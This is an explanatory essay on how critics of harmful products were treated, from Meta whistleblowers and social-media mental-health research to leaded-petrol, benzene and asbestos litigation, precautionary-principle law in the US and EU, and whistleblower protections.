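In June 2026 Sarah Wynn-Williams sued to overturn the order and the severance agreement, which she says she signed under duress. According to ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026), she says in the lawsuit that Meta wants $50,000 for each breach and has sent people to photograph her at public events. Meta also objected when she sat silently on a festival panel with other critics. The surveillance is her allegation, but seeking damages for each breach penalises her for speaking. In late November she told an audience in London that "The people who know are on the inside," but she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*,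 quotes her essay, where she wrote that she was scared of being "crushed and bankrupted".

### How outside researchers lost access

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers used these copies to check the company's public archive of advertisements and found many missing or wrongly labelled. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its other research tools. It said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to stop this. The researchers replied that they collected only the advertisements and the advertisers' names. A commission official then wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for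 research in the public interest. Facebook had reason to worry about privacy, since the scandal behind the order began with an academic who harvested users' data, but the order did not require it to disable the researchers' accounts.

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that had reported a rise in hateful posts after Elon Musk bought the company. X alleged that the group had collected data improperly and selected it to frighten advertisers, costing X tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The group had still spent months on legal work, and other researchers now knew that a critical report could bring a lawsuit.

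CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were attracting the most reactions. Reporters used it to show that right-wing commentators often topped the daily list in the United States. Facebook objected, correctly, that reactions did not measure how many people had seen a post, but only Facebook had those figures. The company closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which it said was more complete. The library includes view counts, but academics and non-profit groups must apply to use it, and most commercial newsrooms cannot get access.

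### What the surveys found

Without the companies' records, most researchers asked teenagers how long they spent online and how they felt. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then at Oxford, examined three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). Researchers can find almost any result by selectively choosing which questions measure well-being and which other differences between teenagers to allow for, so Orben and Przybylski ran many thousands of reasonable combinations and compared all the results. Technology use was linked to lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being between teenagers. In one survey, regularly eating potatoes was linked to lower well-being almost as strongly.

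Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, replied with two colleagues in 2020. They objected that the analysis combined boys with girls, and social media with television and other screen use. They put the correlation between social media and poor mental health in girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20. The analysis's figure of 0.4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

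The difference matters because even a small correlation can involve many people. Suppose that half of teenagers are light users and half are heavy users, and that 10 per cent of the light users are depressed. If the correlation is 0.06, about 12 per cent of the heavy users would be depressed, and if it is 0.20, about 19 per cent would be. Neither correlation shows that heavy use causes depression, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

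### Facebook's spread and experiments with quitting

Facebook's early history provided a better test. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates of its arrival with a long-running survey of student health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it:

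effect = (after − before)<sub>with Facebook</sub> − (after − before)<sub>still waiting</sub>.

When Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations relative to the change at other colleges over the same period. Comparing changes in this way removes the influence of anything that affected all students, such as the economy, and of permanent differences between colleges. The result assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also concerns college students and an early Facebook that had no algorithmic feed for most of the study period.

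In a randomised experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who deactivated it freed up about an hour a day, knew less about the news, and reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who kept their accounts.

In 2025, Allcott and a larger team reported a far bigger experiment, carried out with Meta during the 2020 election, on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some stopped using the platform for six weeks before the vote, and others for only one week. On a measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, the six-week group scored better than the one-week group by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among Instagram users. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the median to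 about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect appeared mainly in women under 25.

These results suggest that the average harm to adults is real but small. However, participants knew which group they were in and might have felt better because they expected to. The experiments included no children. They also removed individuals whose friends stayed online, so they could not measure the benefit of everyone leaving together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would pay about $28 to have all the students at their university, themselves included, leave.

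### Haidt and Twenge against their critics

Nobody in the dispute about teenagers denies that reported depression rose in American surveys. The share of girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2011 to 20 per cent in 2017. Twenge argued in *iGen* (2017) that smartphones were the most likely cause, because the rise began as most teenagers were getting them. Haidt extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He pointed out that similar rises occurred at about the same time in other English-speaking countries and in Scandinavia, and that girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram more, suffered most. He also argued that constant phone use displaced sleep, play and time with friends, which would harm even children who were not on the platforms.

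Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that its central claim was "not supported by science". She said hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones. Studies that followed teenagers over time often suggested that those who already had problems used social media more. She worried that blaming phones would distract from other causes, such as poverty, violence and discrimination, and from the shortage of treatment.

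Others questioned the trends. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that much of the apparent rise in suicidal behaviour among teenagers at New Jersey hospitals came from new rules on screening and record-keeping. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that many of these experiments lasted only days, that people may still miss their apps in that time, and that longer experiments tended to show a benefit. Haidt also asked what other cause could have affected so many countries at once, though the lack of a good alternative is weak evidence for his explanation.

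Official reviewers of the same studies reached different conclusions because they differed on whether harm or safety had to be proved. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children. Later that year a committee of the National Academies said that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the whole population.

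### Averages and severe harm

A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of 2 per cent of users by a full standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even the 2025 experiment was too small. If some users also benefited, the average might not fall at all.

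For *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent* (2020), Ine Beyens and colleagues asked 63 Dutch teenagers about their mood six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent tended to feel worse and the rest felt no different. The study was small and could not prove that social media caused these changes, but it shows how a girl who blames Instagram for her eating disorder and a researcher who reports a tiny average effect could both be right.

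Some harms can be shown without statistics. In sexual extortion, a criminal usually poses as a girl, persuades a boy to send a naked picture, and threatens to show it to his friends unless he pays. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides to such schemes between October 2021 and March 2023. The messages, some sent within hours of the death, record who did what. The remaining question is how far the platform's design made the crime easier, for example by showing the criminal a list of the victim's friends. Instagram began hiding these lists from suspicious accounts in 2024. Someone can reject Haidt's theory about the whole generation and still think Instagram made this change too late.

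### What the courts brought out

Haugen's documents led to hearings, which led to lawsuits. Lawyers could then use discovery, in which a court makes each side hand over relevant records, to obtain evidence that researchers could not. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and one employee worried that keeping quiet about the results would look like what the tobacco companies had done. A Meta spokesman said the study had stopped because its method was flawed. If participants expected to feel better without Facebook, that could explain the result, but outsiders could not judge this while the study was secret.

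Section 230, an American law of 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the claimants attacked the design of the products, such as videos that start automatically. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that the claimant in the next Los Angeles test case, a Florida teenager, dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after the other companies had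 settled with him.

The Los Angeles verdict does not settle whether social media has caused the rise in teenage depression. Jurors had to decide whether negligence had probably contributed to one woman's illness. They also judged the witnesses, and did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*.

In New Mexico, another jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March for misleading the public about safety. The case covered sexual exploitation as well as mental health. In August the judge found that the design of Facebook and Instagram had contributed to depression, self-harm and eating disorders among young people. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The finding applied to the whole state, but it was one judge's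 view of disputed evidence, and Meta said it would appeal.

The largest case never reached a verdict. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court for designing addictive products and hiding the risks. Shortly before the trial, the judge refused to bar Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, from testifying and called the company's request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. Béjar then testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly. In the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years, while still denying the claims. The average annual payment is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

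Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, describes the other terms, which needed the judge's approval. Users under 18 would have a two-hour daily limit and could not use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agreed. An independent auditor would have broad access to Meta's information and could speak directly to the states' lawyers. The auditor could check Meta's claims about its safety features, which Béjar and Haugen could do only while they worked there.

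### Europe's access rules and Australia's age limit

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data without a lawsuit. Since 29 October 2025, researchers studying serious risks to society, including risks to children's health, have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms. The regulator decides whether they qualify. A company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way of providing the data. The law also covers publicly visible posts, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to them. The new right could remove much of the companies' control over research, although a regulator cannot make a company provide data it never recorded.

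Australia acted without waiting for such research. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law does not punish children or their parents.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s has so far changed behaviour only modestly. The online safety regulator found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March, and the share using any platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Most children who had accounts before the law still had one or had made another. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms. Children's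 use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia found much the same when they followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and relatives. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. Britain, France and several other countries have moved towards similar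 limits.

Passing a ban does not prove that social media harms children. These early results cannot show whether the ban makes children healthier, because most of them still use social media. Researchers could eventually compare children just below the age limit with those just above it, but only if the law creates a much larger gap in social media use between the two groups.

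## Laws that allow action before harm is proved

At the lead conference of May 1925, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told the delegates that no federal law gave jurisdiction over leaded petrol. The critics therefore had to persuade the companies. In 1970 Congress gave the new EPA power over fuel additives. Critics could then try to persuade the agency instead, and how much evidence they needed depended on a few words in the statute.

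### Three tests for one additive

Some laws let a regulator act only after a product has harmed someone. Others require proof of a significant risk, and some let the regulator act on a reasonable judgement that the product endangers health.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new petrol additive leaves the exhaust as fine dust, builds up in bone and damages the nerves of rats at high doses. A hundred million people will breathe it, and nobody has recorded a victim. Scientists put the chance that it harms people at street levels at 20 per cent. If it does, it will disable one person in 1,000 over a lifetime. The expected number of victims is

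0.2 × 100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 20,000.

| Test | What the regulator must show | Result for the additive |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | The product has already hurt people | No action |
| Significant risk | A significant risk is more likely than not | No action, because the chance is only 20 per cent |
| Endangerment | A reasoned judgement that weighs likelihood against severity | Action allowed |

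If a further animal study raised the chance to 60 per cent, the regulator could act under the significant-risk test too. But someone would have to pay for that study, and sales would continue in the meantime. Under the actual-harm test, the regulator would still have to wait until people had been harmed. In practice, regulators seldom have a figure as precise as 20 per cent, so much of the argument in court is about how far they may rely on judgement.

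### The lead rule and the first ruling

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead. It had not decided by October 1973, when a court gave it 30 days to do so in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The resulting rule would cut lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of petrol over five years. The EPA justified the rule by finding "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, particularly children, but did not claim that lead from exhaust had by itself made anyone ill.

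The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and others sued. They argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the EPA had to find that petrol lead caused this harm "in and of itself", without counting lead from other sources.

The case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In December 1974 a panel overturned the rule by two votes to one. Judge Malcolm Wilkey gave the majority's reasons the following month in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). He did not accept all of the companies' argument, and thought it would be "preposterous" to ignore the lead people got from food. But he held that the EPA had to show that petrol added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this extra lead caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the public.

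Wilkey also rejected the distinction between actual and potential harm. He wrote that the only convincing proof that lead would hurt people was that it already had. He added that professional gamblers assess risks using facts, not hunches.

### The full court's reading of "will endanger"

All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, and in March 1976 the court upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the first ruling, wrote the court's opinion in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. He pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it, so a law against danger must allow action before anyone is hurt.

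Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be "probable", but Wright rejected this too. He wrote that danger depends on both the likelihood of harm and its severity, so a regulator may act on a small risk of a great harm or a larger risk of a lesser one. He relied partly on a recent case in which another court had ordered a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where nearby towns got their drinking water. No one had proved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but the court thought a reasonable medical concern was enough because the possible harm was so serious.

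The drafting of the Act also supported Wright. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that required "specific findings" drawn from medical and scientific evidence. Congress instead adopted looser wording from the Senate, under which the EPA only had to consider such evidence.

Wright used an example to explain the problem of exposure from several sources. If lead from the air put 30 micrograms into every 100 grams of a person's blood, and lead from food put in another 30, neither amount would be dangerous alone by the standards of the time, but the total of 60 would be. If the EPA had to judge each source separately, it could never regulate any of them, except perhaps lead paint. Wright compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone attempting suicide. Petrol supplied about 90 per cent of the lead in the air and was the easiest large source to reduce,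 so the EPA could start there.

The court let the EPA draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theory, but not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges had to check that the agency's reasoning was rational and, if it was, uphold the decision even if they would have decided differently. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and Wright said the court might well also have upheld a decision to leave lead alone. A critic could therefore use the law to get a warning taken seriously, but could not count on it to force a restriction. Even a law that puts the burden of proof on manufacturers may achieve little if the agency backs down, as the FDA did over antibiotics in feed.

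### Wilkey's dissent

In 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Wilkey repeated most of his argument but put more weight on the evidence and the procedure. He listed objections from the White House science office and the departments of Commerce, the Interior and Health. The health secretary, Elliot Richardson, had written that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public.

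After these criticisms, the EPA changed the evidence it relied on. The formal comment period closed in March 1973, but important studies of city children reached the agency only that autumn. According to Wilkey, only one company sent a substantial critique of the new health argument before the EPA issued the rule. The majority replied that the new studies had been available to the companies and the public well before then.

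The national blood surveys later supported the EPA's judgement about petrol. They do not settle Wilkey's complaint about procedure, the stronger part of the dissent, because an agency can be right about a hazard and still give its opponents too little chance to answer. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted that the judges were deeply divided. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the ruling stood on a one-vote majority.

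### The 1977 amendments

The next year Congress wrote the majority's approach into the Clean Air Act. Several sections now let the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The House committee said it wanted the agency to assess risks rather than wait for proof of actual harm. The section on national air quality standards had covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, and Congress replaced that actual-harm test too. Wright had contrasted the older wording with "will endanger" to show how much less "will endanger" required.

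A new provision on the ozone layer went further by requiring the EPA to propose controls on any substance that might reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere, if that effect might reasonably be anticipated to endanger people. Both the effect and the danger could be predictions, as they still were for CFCs in 1977.

The agencies that banned CFC aerosols in 1978 used laws other than the ozone provision. But the provision required the EPA to act as well as allowing it to, and critics could sue the agency if it failed to do so. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 1984, after the EPA had let its proposal on other uses of CFCs lapse. The settlement committed the agency to a decision in 1987, the year of the Montreal Protocol.

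### Benzene and the significant-risk test

By the 1970s, benzene was known to cause leukaemia in heavily exposed workers. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but it assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest limit it thought employers could achieve.

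The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not have to calculate the risk exactly, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

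Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers, although Congress had passed the law to protect them. Later events partly supported both justices. OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. The risk was therefore far above Stevens's threshold, and OSHA could show it with existing methods. But the agency did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987. Occupational health specialists William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above that limit in the intervening years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

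### Why proof of harm did not save the asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of study, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, which had by then killed many thousands of workers. The agency used the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covered any "unreasonable risk" but required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

In 1991 a federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures, such as warning labels, or the dangers of substitutes. Brakes made without asbestos, for example, might cause more crashes. For some products the ban would also have cost tens of millions of dollars for each life saved.

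The court had a point about substitutes. When refiners took lead out of petrol, many of them turned to another additive, MTBE, to prevent knock. The law professor Thomas McGarity describes how MTBE then polluted groundwater that cities across the United States used for drinking. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider replacements before prohibiting an additive, but Wright had noted that this requirement did not strictly apply to the lead rule, which only limited the amount of lead.

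However, comparing a ban with every milder option takes a great deal of time and evidence, and opponents can always propose another option. The requirement to make this comparison could therefore delay a ban for decades, even after critics had proved the harm. After 1991 the EPA made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the statute in 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

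### Pfizer and the precautionary principle in Europe

U.S. law has no general precautionary principle, so whether regulators can act before harm is proved depends largely on the wording of each statute. In the European Union, the Maastricht Treaty made the principle a basis of environmental policy in 1993, and the courts extended it to public health.

Pfizer, the only maker of the growth promoter virginiamycin, tested the principle in court after the EU's Council, which represents the member governments, banned the drug in 1998. Virginiamycin was closely related to a new medicine for infections that vancomycin could no longer cure, but the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to a press notice from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judge found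 that resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out and that its consequences would be very serious.

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002 in two judgments, whose official announcement Times Higher Education reprinted. The legal commentary *Precautionary Principle* quotes the court's ruling that the EU did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. To depart from its scientists' advice, the Council also had to give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

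Under this ruling, a regulator could probably restrict the hypothetical petrol additive because of the rat experiments and the build-up in bone. A theory about how it might damage nerves would probably not be enough without experiments to support it.

European courts have sometimes used the precautionary principle against regulators who did too little. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden challenged it. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. Wright's court, by contrast, might have left the EPA free not to act.

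### Do loose tests allow weak evidence?

Critics of these rulings argue that a word such as "endanger" sets no minimum level of evidence. Almost any product has some study against it, they say, so an agency could ban what it dislikes and call the decision precaution. Pfizer supports this argument, because politicians overrode their own advisory committee. A ban may also do harm, as Danish farmers found when more of their piglets fell ill.

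Defenders of these laws reply that courts still demand reasons. In the case about lead, the EPA had to explain its calculations, its choice of studies and its doubts about contrary results. In November 2002, two months after the Pfizer judgment, the same European court annulled the withdrawal of several slimming drugs, partly because regulators had no new scientific evidence against them.

This reply is only partly convincing. A requirement to give reasons can stop an agency that has no evidence, but an agency with weak evidence and good lawyers may satisfy it, especially if judges defer to its expertise. A stricter test would stop more bad bans, but it would also delay good ones, as it did with benzene. The choice between them depends on how often warnings are right and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

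### The 2026 repeal of the greenhouse gas finding

In 2009 the EPA used the 1977 wording to find that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it then limited emissions of these gases from new vehicles. On 12 February 2026 it repealed both the finding and the limits. Its *Final Rule* (2026) leaves regulations on traditional air pollutants in place.

*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) bases the repeal on a legal argument, not on a new finding that greenhouse gases are safe. The agency argues that Congress meant the law to cover pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and did not clearly give the EPA power over global climate change. It also argues that limits on vehicles would be futile. By its calculations, even eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from every American vehicle would change global temperature and sea level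 by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

*Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court had already rejected much of this in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that American vehicles make "a meaningful contribution" to their concentration.

The repeal conflicts with the reasoning about exposure from several sources, though it does not directly challenge Wright's view that the EPA may act before harm has occurred. The EPA now says it should have asked whether emissions from new American vehicles are dangerous by themselves, which resembles the "in and of itself" argument that Ethyl lost in 1976. Wilkey had also reasoned that controlling an additive would help only if its own contribution caused a significant hazard.

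Removing lead from American petrol would eliminate most of the lead in American air, whereas American vehicles produce a small share of the world's greenhouse gases. A court could therefore accept that regulating those vehicles is futile against climate change and still let the EPA add together several local sources of a poison. But if it ruled that each source must be dangerous on its own before the EPA can regulate it, companies could use the ruling to defend many other products.

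Part of Wright's reasoning is out of date. The court gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The precautionary reading is less vulnerable because since 1977 it has rested on words that Congress chose. Either side could cite the ozone provision, which shows that Congress was willing to act on predicted harm to the whole atmosphere, but also that it could name a global problem when it wanted the EPA to deal with one.

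The challenge is before the D.C. Circuit, which also decided the lead case. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that Massachusetts, California and other states filed their petition in March and that the case was still pending on 19 November. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, reports that in April the court put off setting a timetable for the main arguments.

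The opponents also object to the EPA's procedure, much as Wilkey did. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations asked the EPA in April to reconsider, because it had relied on technical analyses done after public comment had closed. In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days over the changed futility analysis, according to Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. In 1976 it was the makers of lead additives who objected to late evidence, and they lost.

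## What critics lost, and the protection open to them

In 2013 David Gee, the European Environment Agency adviser who had written about leaded petrol with Needleman, listed the ways people harass early-warning scientists. These included personal attacks, bans on speaking, obstructed publication, removal from scientific work, lost contracts or funding, misconduct charges, missed promotions, lost staff or facilities, and threats of legal action, but not scientific criticism. The list appears in Cranor's *Protecting early warners and late victims*, a chapter on how the law might help such critics.

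The table applies this list to critics of the five products. "Disputed" means that people disagree about the loss or the reason for it, or that the only evidence is someone's recollection.

| Critic | Main employer | Who controlled the evidence | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Hamilton (lead) | Harvard | Critic | None recorded |
| Yandell Henderson (lead) | Yale | Critic | Contracts (disputed) |
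| Clair Patterson (lead) | Caltech | Critic | Contracts; pressure on Caltech to dismiss him (disputed) |
| Herbert Needleman (lead) | University of Pittsburgh | Critic | Misconduct charge (disputed; inquiries cleared him but found errors) |
| Richard Doll (tobacco) | Medical Research Council | Critic | None recorded |
| Stanton Glantz (tobacco) | University of California | Critic | Part of a grant; personal attacks; lawsuit against his university |
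| Victor DeNoble (tobacco) | Philip Morris | Company | Publication; laboratory and job; freedom to speak until 1994 |
| Jeffrey Wigand (tobacco) | Brown & Williamson | Company | Lawsuit; personal attacks; job (disputed) |
| Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina (CFCs) | University of California | Critics | Personal attacks; Rowland's speaking invitations (disputed) |
| E. S. Anderson (antibiotics) | Public Health Laboratory Service | Critic | Place on the Swann committee (disputed) |
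| Stanley Falkow and Stuart Levy (antibiotics) | Universities | Critics | None recorded, apart from an informal warning to Falkow |
| Sherry Turkle (social media) | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Critic | None recorded |
| Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy (social media) | New York University | Partly the company | Accounts and access to data |
| Tristan Harris (social media) | Google | Critic | None recorded |
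| Sophie Zhang (social media) | Facebook | Company | Job (disputed) |
| Frances Haugen (social media) | Facebook | Company | Attacks on her credibility (disputed) |
| Arturo Béjar (social media) | Facebook | Company | Failed attempt to stop him testifying |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams (social media) | Facebook | Company | Freedom to promote her book; job (disputed) |

### Salaries, data and contracts

Every critic who worked outside the industry kept their post, though some lost contracts, access to data or months of work. Four of the seven company employees lost their jobs, though in three of those cases it is disputed whether criticism was the reason.

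Critics were also less exposed when they didn't rely on a company for their evidence. Doll could publish his own figures, whereas an employee trying to prove a hidden danger often has to copy documents or break a confidentiality agreement, which gives the company grounds to sue. Harris worked for Google but could make his case without its secrets. Edelson and McCoy had university salaries but still depended on Facebook for data.

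The size of the threatened industry explains less about what critics lost than their funding does. Doll's work threatened cigarette makers at least as much as Glantz's did, but the Medical Research Council supported Doll, while Glantz had a grant from an institute whose budget depended on Congress. Henderson and Patterson had secure posts too, but a sponsor could end their outside contracts.

These critics are not a representative sample. Historians remember some of them partly because companies attacked them. Lawsuits opened the tobacco industry's files but not those of most other industries, so "None recorded" may mean only that nobody kept a record. The table also leaves out people who saw what happened to others and kept quiet. Cranor cites some evidence that young scientists avoid controversial fields for fear of harassment.

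### Surveys of researchers

The sociologist Joanna Kempner studied this kind of silence in *The Chilling Effect* (2008). In 2003 members of Congress had questioned federal grants for research on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use, and a list of the researchers circulated in Washington. Kempner interviewed 30 of them and received survey answers from 82, roughly half of those on the list. About half of the 82 said they now kept potentially controversial words out of their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics, even though the National Institutes of Health had defended the grants. About a tenth said the episode had made them more committed to their work.

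In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sent a questionnaire to almost 5,500 scientists at the EPA, and 1,586 (29 per cent) replied. *Interference at the EPA* (2008) reports that 492 of those who replied, or 31 per cent, said they could not voice concerns inside the agency without fear of retaliation. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the other scientists shared this fear, the 492 would make up about 9 per cent of those contacted.

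Employment law offers little help against public hostility when the threats come from strangers. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid-19. Of the 321 who answered, 15 per cent had received death threats. *Nature* did not use a random sample, so the true rate could be much lower.

None of these surveys checked whether the reported retaliation had happened, so they are better evidence that researchers fear retaliation and change their work to avoid it.

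### How whistleblower law works

Whistleblower laws protect employees who make a protected disclosure, which is a report on a subject the law lists, to someone the law allows them to tell. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal staff. Cranor explains that they need only reasonably believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The employee must then connect the report with the penalty. A federal employee has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor". The agency must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the report. If a laboratory demotes a scientist two weeks after a warning and blames poor attendance, the timing may be enough to show that the warning was a contributing factor. The laboratory would then need to produce attendance records and show that it had treated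 other frequent absentees the same way.

The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates complaints of retaliation and can seek to reverse the penalty. It also assesses the warning itself (Devine and Reaves, 2016, *Whistleblowing and research integrity*). If the office finds a "substantial likelihood" that the employee is right, the head of the agency concerned must investigate, and the whistleblower may comment on the resulting report.

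Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers workers in private companies as well as public bodies. It protects those who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers are safer telling their employer or an official regulator than going to the press. Cranor notes that no state agency investigates retaliation for them, so they must take their own case to an employment tribunal. For them to win a claim for unfair dismissal, the tribunal must find that the disclosure was the main reason they were dismissed. South Africa's law of 2000, modelled largely on the British one, also treats a bad reference, or a refusal to give any reference, as a penalty.

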